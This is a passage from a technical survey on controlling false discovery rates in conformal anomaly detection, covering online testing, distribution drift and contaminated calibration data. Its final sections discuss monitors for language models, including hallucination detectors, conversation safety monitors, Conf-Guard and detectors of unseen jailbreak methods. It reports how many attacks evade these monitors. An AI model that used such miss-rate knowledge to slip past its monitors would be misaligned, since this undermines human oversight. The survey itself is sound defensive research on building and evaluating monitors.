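The proof that Batch-BH controls the FDR at every point in the stream relies on two assumptions. The inliers' p-values must be independent of one another and of the anomalies' p-values, across all batches. The procedure must also be monotone, meaning that lowering one p-value never reduces the total number of later alarms. Zrnic and colleagues provide versions that are always monotone, but in their experiments they used the more powerful rule above, which very rarely violated monotonicity.

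They tested it on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained a classifier on 60% of the data, used the legitimate transactions in another 20% for calibration, and screened the remaining 20% at α = 0.10. These are averages over 100 random splits:

| Method | Power | FDR |
|---|---|---|
| Batch-BH, batches of 10 | 0.242 | 0.126 |
| Batch-BH, batches of 100 | 0.299 | 0.102 |
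| Batch-BH, batches of 1,000 | 0.260 | 0.082 |
| LORD, one input at a time | 0.231 | 0.082 |

Batches of 100 caught the most fraud, so larger batches were not always better. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because all the batches shared one calibration set and the p-values were computed without the usual +1. A p-value computed this way can be zero, so BH can raise an alarm even when the level has fallen to zero.

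### Deciding one input at a time

With a single batch, the Batch-BH estimate is simply that batch's level. The operator can set it to α, which gives ordinary BH. With batches of one input, R⁺ is always 1, and the estimate becomes

sum of [threshold / (1 + alarms on other inputs)]

This is nearly the same as the estimate used by LORD, a rule by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari that decides on each input as it arrives. LORD's estimate is the sum of all thresholds so far divided by the number of alarms.

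LORD sets a threshold for each input's p-value and subtracts that threshold from a budget. The budget starts below α, and each alarm adds to it. LORD spreads each addition over later inputs in shrinking portions, so the thresholds fall towards zero during a long run without alarms. With α = 0.10, ten alarms allow the thresholds to add up to 1.

Conformal p-values make this worse because they have a minimum. Suppose the starting allowance is 0.05 and LORD divides it into portions proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. By the sixth input, the threshold is 0.0008. With 999 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so if LORD flags none of the first five inputs, it will never flag any. Krönert and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested LORD and left out the +1 in the p-value formula, so their p-values were no longer valid.

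### Rare anomalies and dependence over time

Rebjock and colleagues designed a version of LORD for streams with few anomalies. It gradually forgets the past: an alarm from k inputs ago counts as δᵏ, where δ is slightly below 1. Old spending fades as well, so the threshold never falls below

αη(1 − δ)

where η is a small constant added to the number of alarms in the denominator of the error rate. With α = 0.10, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, the minimum threshold is 0.001, which a team with 999 calibration inputs can just reach.

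In simulated streams of 20,000 inputs, with anomaly rates from 0.01% to 90%, ordinary LORD lost nearly all its power when anomalies were rare. The new version kept much of its power and held the fading FDR at its 10% target, but its FDR over the whole stream rose as anomalies became rarer. A threshold of 0.001 gives about 20 false alarms in 20,000 inputs. At the lowest anomaly rate there are only two anomalies, so over 90% of alarms would be false. The fading FDR can still be below 10%, because each false alarm soon fades and the long stretches without alarms count as nearly zero.

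Inputs that arrive close together may also have dependent p-values. To handle cases where each p-value depends only on the previous L, Rebjock and colleagues delay the reward for an alarm by L inputs. Their proof then covers a fading version of the mFDR (the pooled rate) rather than the FDR.

They also tested their rules on measurements from computer servers, where 4.16% of the time points were anomalous. None of the rules held the ordinary FDR precisely at its target, though they came much closer with the fading FDR. The rules missed the target partly because each time point was given the smallest p-value from several measurements, with no correction for choosing the smallest.

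Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, use e-values to handle more general dependence. An inlier's e-value must average at most 1 given all earlier decisions, but the values may otherwise depend on one another. Their rule, e-LORD, flags an input if its e-value is at least 1 divided by the current threshold, and keeps

sum of [threshold / (1 + alarms before that input)] ≤ α

In LORD, later alarms reduce how much of the error budget earlier thresholds use. In e-LORD, the amount each threshold uses stays fixed, because under strong dependence one false alarm may lead to others, and these shouldn't free up more budget.

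In simulations with 500 inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours, LORD and e-LORD kept the false discovery rate within the 5% target, though no theorem guarantees this for LORD under that dependence. SAFFRON, a version of LORD that estimates the share of inliers, far exceeded the target. e-LORD also had much more power than e-LOND, an earlier e-value rule that allocates its error budget on a fixed schedule.

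Zhang and colleagues also applied the e-value rules to New York taxi passenger counts, recorded every half hour over seven months that included five known events, such as a marathon and a snowstorm. At α = 0.10, e-LORD flagged 47 time points, four of them outside those events, and e-LOND flagged 33, two of them outside. These counts give false discovery proportions for only one series, so they are weak evidence about the FDR.

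Investigators' findings can also make the budget last longer. In *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection*, Lu, Huo and colleagues (2025) return the threshold used on an input to the budget once someone confirms that the input was an anomaly, since it could not have been a false alarm. This works even if people check only the flagged inputs and report back late. The gain is small when anomalies are rare, because there are few confirmations.

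### One calibration set for every batch

Reusing the calibration set makes the batches dependent. If the set has 199 inputs, an inlier outscores all of them with probability 1/200. If one does, the set's highest score is probably low, and the next inlier outscores the whole set with probability 2/201, nearly twice as high. LORD and Batch-BH assume that earlier results don't change an inlier's chance of a false alarm in this way.

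One solution is a new calibration set for each batch. Zrnic and colleagues proved FDR control for a version of Batch-BH that allows positive dependence (PRDS) within batches but requires independence between them. Its level for each batch is

α × (the batch's share of the budget) × (1 + earlier alarms/m)

The test levels are strict when batches are large. If the operator divides a budget of α = 0.05 equally over 100 batches, the first level is 0.0005. After 20 alarms, the level for a batch of 1,000 inputs rises only to 0.00051. The operator also needs fresh normal data for every batch.

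*An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2024) gives the most direct result for a single calibration set. Its online BH procedure may flag an old input later, but never withdraws an alarm. Each input gets a weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. At any time, the operator finds the largest k for which at least k inputs so far have p-values no higher than αk times their weight, and flags those inputs. If the p-values satisfy PRDS, the FDR stays at or below α at any time fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues' proof of PRDS applies to any number of inputs that share a calibration set, so it covers the whole stream.

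With equal weights over a planned total, online BH ends with the same alarms as BH on the entire stream. It can raise some of them early, but the wait may still be long. Suppose a team plans 100 batches of 1,000 inputs, has 9,999 calibration inputs and uses α = 0.05. Online BH can't raise any alarm until at least 200 inputs qualify together, while BH on one batch needs only two.

The calibration-conditional p-values from the previous section also let us reuse a calibration set. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of that set, they satisfy the validity and independence assumptions of LORD and Batch-BH throughout the stream, but the smallest possible p-value is again larger.

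*Adding inputs to the set.* Lu and colleagues instead add each confirmed inlier to the calibration set before the next input arrives. In the example with 199 calibration inputs, the second inlier must then outscore 200 inputs, including the first inlier. It does so with probability 1/201, whether or not the first inlier's score was extreme. This makes the inliers' p-values independent, and Lu and colleagues prove that a modified online rule keeps the mFDR at or below α. It is an open question whether any such rule controls the FDR. The method also needs an immediate, correct label for every input, flagged or not, which few screening teams could supply.

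*Replacing old inputs.* Krönert and colleagues study a calibration set that moves forward with the stream, along with a window of the m latest inputs. They assume that inputs are independent and that each is an anomaly with probability π. Since the false share of a long stream approaches the mFDR of a single window, they bring the mFDR down to α by running BH at the lower level

α′ = α / (1 + (1 − α)/(mπ))

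With α = 0.10, windows of 100 and 1% anomalies, α′ is about 0.053. The formula assumes that the detector finds nearly every anomaly. The proof also requires p-values far apart in time to be independent, so it does not cover reusing one calibration set forever.

They tested the method on simulated streams of 10,000 inputs with 1% anomalies, 999 calibration inputs and α = 0.10. Anomalies scored either 4 or 3 standard deviations above the inlier average.

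| Calibration | FDR, anomalies at 4 | Anomalies missed | FDR, anomalies at 3 | Anomalies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score distribution | 0.101 | 2% | 0.281 | 79% |
| One fixed set | 0.100 | 3% | 0.348 | 67% |
| Moving set, true labels | 0.100 | 2% | 0.256 | 67% |
| Moving set, detector's own labels | 0.335 | 4% | 0.346 | 69% |

When anomalies were easy to detect, a fixed set kept the average false share at the target, although the share varied more between streams than with a moving set and true labels. When anomalies were weaker, every version failed, because the formula for α′ relies on finding nearly all of them.

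The last row shows the danger of leaving flagged inputs out of the calibration data. Those inputs include false alarms, which are the inliers with the highest scores. Inliers with lower scores take their place, so later p-values are too small and cause more false alarms. At α = 0.20, the FDR for the easy anomalies reached 0.833.

### Where to draw the boundaries

Longer batches bring the overall false share closer to α, but inputs wait longer for a decision. Rebjock and colleagues object to batching for this reason. Suppose a detector catches four anomalies a day on average, however the operator divides the traffic. With BH at α = 0.05 in each batch, Krönert and colleagues' approximation gives:

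| Batch length | Average wait | True alarms per batch | False share of all alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 0.17 | 27% |
| 6 hours | 3 hours | 1 | 10% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 4 | 6% |
| 1 week | 3.5 days | 28 | 5% |

A daily batch is reasonable here if the team can wait that long. Otherwise, the team could keep hourly batches and use the formula for α′ to lower the level to 0.0075. This would bring the false share back to about 5%.

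If the team knows how common anomalies are, it may not need batches. With a window of one input, the formula becomes a fixed p-value threshold of απ/(1 + π − α). For four anomalies among 10,000 daily inputs, this is about 0.00002, close to the threshold that BH would use with either hourly or daily batches at their corrected levels. But if anomalies are rarer than the team assumed, a larger share of flags will be false than planned. BH on longer batches is safer when the team is unsure how common anomalies are, because its threshold adapts to the number of small p-values.

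However long the batches are, the operator has to fix their boundaries before seeing the p-values. Otherwise, they could completely undo the correction by putting each input with a p-value of 0.05 or less in a batch of its own, where BH at α = 0.05 would flag it.

False alarms also become more likely if an operator reruns BH after every new input and closes the batch at the first alarm. Suppose α is 5% and 1,000 inliers arrive with independent, continuous p-values. The chance that some new input has a p-value below α divided by the number of inputs so far is about 31%, so the chance of a false alarm is at least that high. It would be 5% for one run of BH on all 1,000. Closing a batch at midnight or after a set number of inputs avoids this problem, because neither rule depends on the scores.

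An operator who looks at the results to decide when to stop needs a stronger guarantee. Fischer and colleagues proved that, under positive dependence, online BH keeps the FDR at any such stopping time to at most α(1 + ln(1/α)), which is about 20% for α = 0.05. Their e-value version keeps it at or below α under any dependence.

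## What happens when normal inputs drift or the data are tampered with?

The guarantees so far assume that the calibration inputs and the inliers in each batch come from the same distribution. But the distribution of normal inputs often changes between calibration and deployment, for example when a company gains a new kind of customer. This change is called covariate shift, and it can make harmless inputs look anomalous.

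Suppose a company calibrates a detector for its support chatbot on 1,000 normal requests, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish. Spanish requests tend to score higher because the detector trained on few of them. Suppose 1% of normal English requests and 10% of normal Spanish ones score at or above a certain cut-off, which is 1.9% of all normal requests in the calibration mix (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%). The company then opens in a new market, and half of its normal requests are in Spanish. The share at or above the cut-off rises to 5.5%, so the false-alarm rate nearly triples, even though the requests within each language haven't changed.

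The shift breaks exchangeability. A new normal request has a 50% chance of being in Spanish and a calibration request has a 10% chance, so swapping the two would change their joint distribution.

The error is proportionally worse at the strict thresholds that BH uses. In the normal-distribution example, inlier scores average 0 and anomaly scores average 3. If drift raises the inliers' average to 0.5, the false-alarm rate at a p-value threshold of 0.05 becomes 12.6%, or 2.5 times the nominal rate. At a threshold of 0.0005, it becomes 0.26%, more than five times the nominal rate. With 50 anomalies among 10,000 inputs, a very large calibration set and an α of 0.10, BH would flag about 21 inliers and 18 anomalies, so about 54% of the alarms would be false.

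### A shift in the whole stream or a few anomalies

Under the definitions used so far, every input that arrives after a shift is an anomaly, because it does not come from the reference distribution. The operator therefore needs a new null hypothesis, that the input comes from the current distribution of normal inputs. In the rest of the discussion of drift, "inlier" means an input from this distribution.

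The p-values of a whole batch can help distinguish a shift from a few anomalies. A few anomalies add some very small p-values and leave the rest spread evenly between 0 and 1, whereas a shift can move most of them. With 50 anomalies among 10,000 inputs and no drift, about 50% of the p-values are below 0.5. If the inliers' average score rises to 0.5, about 69% are. A large volume of spam could have the same effect as a harmless shift, so someone has to look at a sample of the new inputs to check whether they are harmless.

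### Weighted conformal p-values

If the operator knows how the distribution has changed, they can correct the p-values by giving more weight to calibration inputs of the kinds that have become more common. Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this approach for conformal prediction in 2019. The weight of an input x is a density ratio:

w(x) = density of x among current inliers / density of x among calibration inputs

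In the chatbot example, the weight is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, for an English request and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a Spanish one. The weighted p-value is

p = (new input's weight + total weight of calibration inputs that score at least as high) / (new input's weight + total weight of all calibration inputs)

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Suppose nine English and ten Spanish calibration requests score at least as high as a new Spanish request. The ordinary p-value is 20/1,001, or 0.020. The weighted one is (5 + 5 + 50)/(5 + 500 + 500) = 60/1,005, or 0.060, which is close to the true share of 5.5%.

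To see why this works, suppose we mix the new inlier with the calibration inputs and forget which one is new. Without a shift, each input is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, a Spanish request is nine times as likely to be the new one as an English request. In general, the probability is proportional to the weight, so the p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the inputs that score at least as high as the new one.

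Sometimes the operator knows the weights exactly. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2023) gives the example of a team that includes extra female users in a reference set of normal transactions to balance the sexes. The sampling rates then determine the weights.

Weighting also changes the smallest possible p-value, which now depends on the input:

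smallest p-value = new input's weight / (new input's weight + total weight of all calibration inputs)

In the example, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0050 for a Spanish request and 0.0006 for an English one, compared with 0.0010 without weights. In a batch of 1,000 with an α of 0.10, BH can't flag a Spanish request unless it flags at least 50 inputs in total. Without weights, the minimum would be ten inputs.

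Unequal weights also make the p-values noisier. A common measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. The 1,000 calibration requests have an effective sample size of 360. Hennhöfer and Preisach caution that this number doesn't determine power, because it is the same whether the large weights fall on high or low scores.

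### Why the weights undermine BH's guarantee

BH controls the FDR for ordinary conformal p-values because they satisfy PRDS, meaning roughly that they tend to rise and fall together. Jin and Candès proved that weighted p-values can violate PRDS.

The reason is that the denominator now varies with the calibration set. Suppose there are 92 calibration inputs, and the batch contains input A and a higher-scoring input C, both with a weight of 1. Thirty calibration inputs with a weight of 1 outscore A, and nine of them also outscore C. Two more calibration inputs have a weight of 10 and score between A and C. The remaining 60 have a weight of 1 and score below A. If two low-scoring inputs with a weight of 1 took the place of the two heavy ones, the p-values would change as follows:

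| Calibration set | p-value of A | p-value of C |
|---|---|---|
| Two heavy inputs between A and C | 51/111 = 0.46 | 10/111 = 0.09 |
| Two low-scoring light inputs instead | 31/93 = 0.33 | 10/93 = 0.11 |

A's p-value falls while C's rises. With equal weights, the denominator would always be 93, and lowering a calibration score could never raise a p-value.

Jin and Candès found that PRDS is most likely to fail when inputs with unusual scores also have large weights. This often happens under drift, because the inputs that have become more common are often the ones the detector scores as unusual.

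### Weighted conformalized selection

Jin and Candès restore the guarantee with a procedure called weighted conformalized selection (WCS). It gives each input in the batch its own threshold:

1. Choose an input from the batch and treat it as an extra calibration input.
2. Compute weighted p-values for the other inputs in the batch against this enlarged calibration set. Give the chosen input a p-value of zero, run BH on the whole batch, and let K be the number of flags.
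3. Make the chosen input a candidate if its own weighted p-value is at most αK/m.
4. Repeat for every input in the batch, then prune the candidates.

K depends on the enlarged calibration set as a whole, not on which of its members came from the batch, so given the contents of that set, K is independent of the chosen inlier's p-value. The proof that BH controls the false discovery rate for independent p-values still applies, provided each false alarm adds only 1/K to the false discovery proportion.

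Pruning is necessary because the final number of alarms can be smaller than K. Suppose there are five candidates, each with K = 20. If the operator flagged all five, each false alarm would add 1/5 to the false discovery proportion instead of 1/20. One version of pruning uses a single random number to decide whether to keep all five candidates, with probability 1/4, or drop them all. Each false candidate then adds 1/4 × 1/5 = 1/20 on average, as the proof requires.

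Jin and Candès proved that the FDR is at most α times the share of inliers if the weights are the true ones and the inputs are independent, for any size of calibration set. A version without random numbers has the same guarantee but often flags nothing, so they recommend random pruning.

The true weights are usually unknown. A team can estimate them by training a classifier to distinguish old normal inputs from current ones, since the classifier's odds for "current" are proportional to the density ratio. If the team estimates the weights on separate data and every estimate is within a factor γ of the true weight, the FDR is at most about αγ². For α = 0.10 and γ = 1.5, that limit is about 22.5%.

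### How far can plain BH exceed its target?

Plain BH on weighted p-values is simpler than WCS and involves no pruning. Jin and Candès showed that it controls the FDR in the limit of a very large calibration set if the weights are bounded, and its FDR stayed within the target in all their experiments. On a bank's marketing data, the two methods gave different results for at most five of about 3,700 inputs. Jin and Candès left open whether plain BH always controls the FDR with a finite calibration set.

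Lim (2026), in *Almost Controlled*, proved that the FDR can exceed α by giving two counterexamples, both computed with exact fractions. The first has five calibration inputs and a batch of two inputs, both null. At an α of 0.80, its FDR is 80.02%. The second concerns a related task, selecting candidates whose unknown outcome is above a threshold. It has 80 calibration inputs and a batch of eight, and its largest weight is 137 times the smallest. At an α of 0.10, its FDR is 11.36%.

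Lim also proved a limit on the excess. Let B be the largest weight divided by the smallest, κ = B/n and x = Bm/(nα). If B is at most n, then

FDR/α − 1 ≤ κ + 1.612√((1 + κ)x) + 2.7726(2 + (1 + κ)α/3)x

When x is small, the limit is roughly proportional to √x. Lim found constructions whose excess grows at the same rate, though the proof uses a limiting model. In these worst cases, a group of non-null inputs shares one p-value close to a BH threshold. If the calibration set happens to contain too few heavily weighted inputs, BH counts the group and loosens its threshold. The same shortage also makes the p-values of the null inputs too small.

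The risk appears to be lower in anomaly detection. In the limiting model, this mechanism can't raise the FDR above its target once B/n is small enough. If the whole batch is inliers, the FDR exceeds its target by an amount of order B/n for a fixed batch size, though this excess can grow with the batch size.

Lim then searched numerically for bad cases, including ones from anomaly detection. When B/n was at most 0.1, FDR/α − 1 never exceeded 0.17√x. The largest excess in any case was 51%, which would mean an FDR of about 15% at an α of 0.10, and it required a weight ratio of about ten times the number of calibration inputs. For the chatbot's weight ratio of 9, a batch of 100 and an α of 0.10, the two limits are:

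| Calibration inputs | Proved limit on the FDR | Limit from the numerical search |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 76% | 11.6% |
| 100,000 | 20% | 10.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 12% | 10.2% |

An operator can allow for the excess by running BH at a lower level. With 10,000 calibration inputs, the numerical rule gives 0.085 instead of 0.10. This level has no guarantee, and Lim did not repeat the search at the lowered levels. A guaranteed correction would reduce power far more at this calibration size. Errors in the weights are probably a bigger danger than the dependence between p-values, since weights that are off by even a factor of 1.5 raise the proved limit for WCS to 22.5%.

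### The cost in power

Hennhöfer and Preisach tested ordinary BH and WCS on their eight public data sets with three detectors, using batches of 100 with five anomalies and an α of 0.10. They created artificial shifts, so they knew the true weights, and they also estimated the weights with logistic regression. They measured the size of a shift by the overlap between the old and new distributions, where 1 means that the two are identical. The median overlap was 0.83 for the milder shift and 0.44 for the stronger one. (In the chatbot example it is 0.6.)

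| Method | Median power, milder shift | Median power, stronger shift | Median FDR, stronger shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| BH without weights | 0.099 | 0.308 | 24.8% |
| WCS, true weights | 0.081 | 0.108 | 5.1% |
| WCS, estimated weights | 0.052 | 0.110 | 5.7% |

Under the stronger shift, unweighted BH had a median FDR of 2.48 times its target. Its high power is misleading because the shift made p-values too small for both inliers and anomalies. Under the milder shift, unweighted BH had no guarantee but rarely exceeded its target by a clear margin, so weighting mostly just reduced power. The two experiments also used different calibration sizes, 2,000 for the milder shift and 1,000 for the stronger one, so the columns are not directly comparable.

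Logistic regression worked well under the stronger shift because that shift had the simple form logistic regression assumes. When Hennhöfer and Preisach made the shift depend on an interaction between two features, the average FDR of WCS with logistic regression exceeded the target in 12 of 24 combinations of data set and detector. More data for estimating the weights did not help, because logistic regression could not represent the shift. With a random forest, the average FDR still exceeded the target in nine combinations. A team that doesn't know the true weights can't tell which kind of shift it has.

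Capping extreme weights is not a reliable remedy either. In the case where logistic regression worked well, capping weights at three times the average nearly doubled the median power, from 0.110 to 0.204. But it also raised the median FDR from 5.7% to 10.0%, because the capped weights no longer described the current inliers.

Part of the lost power comes from WCS itself. In one simulation, the shift affected a feature that had no influence on the scores, so BH without weights was still valid. With 1,000 calibration inputs, unweighted BH had a power of 0.570, while the candidates from WCS had a power of 0.324 before pruning and 0.165 after it. The FDR before pruning was 11.5%, above the 10% target, so pruning was needed to control it. A team should therefore check whether a shift has changed the scores of normal inputs before using weights.

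If the team can collect new normal inputs, recalibrating on them is usually better than reweighting. In a simulation with an overlap of 0.50, WCS had a power of 0.232 with 1,000 old calibration inputs and 0.454 with 5,000. With only 1,000 inputs from the new distribution, its power was 0.559.

### What reweighting cannot repair

Weights can only adjust the influence of inputs that the calibration set could contain. If the chatbot starts to receive normal requests in Portuguese and the calibration distribution has none, the density ratio for those requests has a zero denominator, and we can't learn how they score by reweighting the calibration data. If Portuguese requests are possible but very rare in the calibration data, the weights are defined, but the p-values depend heavily on a few inputs.

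The weights also have to account for the change that occurred. Weights based on language alone can correct for a larger share of Spanish requests, but not for a change in what Spanish-speaking customers ask about. A team could add the topic to the weights, but weights based on more features are harder to estimate.

Estimating the weights requires a sample of current normal inputs, which can be hard to obtain if anomalies are mixed in with the traffic. Hennhöfer and Preisach tried estimating them from the test batch, anomalies included, but only as a stress test without a guarantee. A classifier trained this way may give the anomalies large weights, as if they were part of the drift, which raises their smallest possible p-values.

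Reweighting by density does not fix dependence over time either. Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the order of temporal data and the location of spatial data carry information, which violates exchangeability even if the overall distribution stays the same.

### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

A calibration set of supposedly normal inputs may contain unnoticed anomalies. Those that score high raise the p-values of later inputs. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration inputs are hidden anomalies, and a new anomaly outscores all the normal inputs but only half of the hidden anomalies. Its p-value is 11/1,001, or 0.011, instead of about 0.001. In a batch of 1,000 with an α of 0.10, BH can flag this anomaly only if it flags at least 110 inputs in total.

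Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, proved a limit on how such contamination affects the per-input false-alarm rate. Suppose the calibration set contains n0 inliers and n1 anomalies. For a p-value threshold t, let h be the expected share of the hidden anomalies that score above the corresponding cut-off. Their result is equivalent to

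false-alarm rate ≤ t − (h − t) × n1/(n0 + 1)

If hidden anomalies score above the cut-off with a probability h greater than t, the false-alarm rate is below t. With 20 hidden anomalies among 1,000 inputs, t = 0.05 and h = 0.9, it is at most 3.3%. This holds even if the detector ranks anomalies only somewhat above inliers. The false-alarm rate was also below t in the paper's experiments on nine data sets.

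If the hidden anomalies tend to score lower than inliers, the p-values can be too small. But the formula shows that a little contamination can raise the false-alarm rate only slightly. In the example, the rate is at most 5.1% even if h is zero. Contamination therefore mainly reduces power. The theorem covers the false-alarm rate for a single input, not the FDR of a batch.

Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs to remove contamination also removes genuine inliers. Suppose a team deletes the top 20 from a clean set of 1,000. A new inlier then has a 2.1% chance (21/1,001) of outscoring all 980 that remain, which would give it a p-value of 1/981, or about 0.1%. At that threshold, false alarms would be about 20 times as common as they should be. Leaving flagged inputs out of a moving calibration set causes the same problem.

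Bashari and colleagues instead have people check the highest-scoring calibration inputs, for example the top 50, and delete only confirmed anomalies, so the high-scoring inliers stay in the set. In their experiments, this increased power, especially at strict thresholds and when there were few hidden anomalies, and the false-alarm rate stayed near or below its target. The theoretical guarantee is approximate because people check only some of the inputs and choose them by score.

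Deliberate tampering is a separate risk. Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025) show in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg* that BH's FDR guarantee can fail when an adversary alters some of the tested data.

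## Is the false discovery rate controlled when screening inputs to neural networks and language models?

Published detectors for neural networks and language models usually don't control the false discovery rate. Most limit how often a normal input triggers an alarm, rather than the share of alarms that are false. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because some of these detectors use conformal p-values and a version of BH.

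Suppose a detector computes five anomaly scores for each of 1,000 prompts. The operator could control errors in three ways:

- **Limit the per-input false-alarm rate.** If each normal prompt has at most a 5% chance of triggering an alarm, 1,000 normal prompts produce at most 50 false alarms on average.
- **Correct for several tests on one prompt.** Five scores give each prompt five chances to trigger an alarm. If each test has a 5% error rate and the tests are independent, a normal prompt triggers at least one alarm 22.6% of the time. A correction across the five scores can bring this back to 5%, which is still a per-input rate.
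- **Control the FDR across prompts.** This limits the expected share of flagged prompts that are normal. It requires one p-value for each prompt and a correction across all 1,000.

An operator can run BH across the five scores for each prompt or across the 1,000 prompts. When a prompt is normal, all five of its null hypotheses are true, so the FDR across its scores is the probability of a false alarm on that prompt. Running BH across scores therefore limits the false alarm rate for each prompt but does not correct for testing the other 999.

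### Image classifiers

Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs that a model may not handle reliably because they differ from its training data. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) combines up to 11 scores for each image. Most of the scores each measure how unusual the activity in one layer of the classifier is, and one uses the classifier's final output.

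Adding the scores together can hide an anomaly. If an anomaly raises one score by as much as it lowers another, the sum stays the same. Magesh and colleagues instead convert each of the K scores to a conformal p-value, using 5,000 calibration images. They flag the image if, for any rank j, the jth smallest p-value is at most

αj / [K × (1 + ε) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

The sum in the denominator is the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which allows for any kind of dependence. It is needed because all K p-values come from the same image, whereas the proof that conformal p-values are PRDS covers independent inputs. The factor 1 + ε allows for an unlucky calibration set. With 11 scores, α = 0.10 and ε = 1, the smallest p-value triggers an alarm on its own if it is at most 0.0015. If the calibration set is large enough, the per-input false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over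 the choice of calibration set.

In tests on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, images from four other collections were mixed in. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the combined method flagged 97% to 98% of the images from each of the four. The best single type of score flagged 92% to 96%, and the worst flagged 73% to 81%.

Reehorst and Schniter (2025, *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection*) merge up to 24 scores into one number before calibrating it. Each image then has a single conformal p-value, so they don't need to correct across scores. They tighten the threshold to allow for a calibration set that happens to be unrepresentative. With 1,000 calibration images, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.10, an operator would flag p-values up to about 0.041 instead of 0.05.

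At a false-alarm rate of 5%, this method caught 95% to 99% of images from three other collections, but only 54% of those from CIFAR-100, which contains similar photographs. Merging the same scores with BH lowered the average AUROC from 0.968 to 0.956. BH depends mainly on the smallest p-values, while Reehorst and Schniter's statistic adds up moderate evidence from many scores. They set the thresholds for these detection rates on the test images, so the rates don't show how many detections would be lost with the stricter threshold.

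Both methods could be extended to control the FDR across images. Reehorst and Schniter's method produces one p-value per image, so an operator could apply BH to those p-values directly. With Magesh and colleagues' method, the operator would first have to turn the combined result into a single anomaly score and calibrate that score on a second held-out set.

### Hallucination detection

In *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) apply the same rule to hallucinations, which are confident but wrong answers. The null hypothesis is that the model usually answers the prompt correctly, so a prompt is an anomaly if the model does not, however common or strange the prompt is. For each prompt, they generate 20 answers and compute four scores that measure how much the answers disagree. The calibration set contains 1,000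 prompts for which at least 18 of the 20 answers resembled a reference answer.

At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the method caught 57% to 71% of hallucination-prone prompts in one set of questions and 82% to 91% in another, depending on the language model. Some single scores did slightly better in certain cases, but in another case one caught only 30%.

These results do not test the guarantee, because Li and colleagues chose the thresholds empirically to give a 10% false-alarm rate. They also note that 1,000 calibration prompts are too few for a strong guarantee. With 1,000 prompts and ε = 1, their theorem would allow the false-alarm rate to exceed 10% for up to about 32% of calibration sets. With 3,000 prompts, that limit would fall below 1%.

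### Monitoring whole conversations

With an independent 5% false-alarm rate at each of 20 turns, a harmless conversation would trigger at least one alarm 64% of the time.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid this by calibrating on complete sequences of model output, such as all the replies in a conversation. A separate model estimates the probability that the sequence is safe so far, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time this estimate falls below a threshold. With n safe calibration sequences, a threshold is acceptable if

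(1 + number of safe sequences that would trigger an alarm) / (n + 1) ≤ α

This is the conformal p-value formula, applied to the lowest safety estimate in each sequence. It limits the average false-alarm rate per safe sequence, regardless of how the steps within a sequence depend on one another. A stricter version gives a guarantee that holds for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets.

In tests on harmful content, both versions kept false alarms within the limit. They caught nearly all harmful outputs when the safety model was trained for that task, but less than 80% when a general-purpose safety classifier classified conversations with human testers.

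Their experiments on mathematics problems show why the FDR can vary widely under the same per-sequence limit. At a limit of 30%, the monitor caught about 90% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B, a small model that solves 26% of the problems. If the false-alarm rate was also 30%, about 10% of the alarms were false. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 75% of alarms would be false for Claude Haiku 4.5, which solves 90% of the problems.

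Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, limit missed attacks instead of false alarms. They calibrate on malicious conversations labeled to show when the model first gives an unsafe response. The method is guaranteed to stop at least a chosen share of such conversations before the user sees that response, but it doesn't limit how many harmless conversations it stops. Stopping every conversation would satisfy the guarantee, and with 15 calibration conversations, the method has to do this for any target above 15/16, or 93.75%.

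Conf-Guard's score can combine an existing classifier's output with the distance to the five most similar harmless examples. At a threshold that wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations, 3% to 13% of attacks got through in computer-generated conversations. When the attacks were based on human-written prompts and the harmless conversations came from real users, 20% to 47% of attacks got through.

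### Detecting new kinds of attack

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests whether prompts in a stream made up entirely of attacks come from a method the developer already knows. The "normal" reference data are therefore known attacks, and a false alarm is a known attack that the detector mistakes for a new one.

For each known method, the detector measures how far the model's internal representation of a prompt is from those of earlier attacks, and converts the distance to a conformal p-value. It averages −log p over the last ten prompts and keeps the average for the best-fitting method. It raises an alarm when this average stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row. An alarm requires every known method to fit poorly, so testing against more methods does not create extra false alarms the way testing more scores does.

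The theorem bounds the chance of an alarm at one fixed time while the prompts come from a known method. Qian and colleagues choose the threshold using validation streams, so the theorem does not set an error rate in advance. In their main test, the detector raised no false alarms in 1,835 streams that each used a single known method, and it detected 46% of new methods. An alternative that uses the stream's whole history detected 65%, also with no false alarms.

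### FDR control across prompts

The malicious-prompt experiment by Lee and colleagues used a method that controls the FDR across a batch. They represented each prompt numerically with three language-processing models and applied Isolation Forests of four sizes to each representation, which gave 12 detectors. For each prompt in the batch, their method combined the three most promising detectors.

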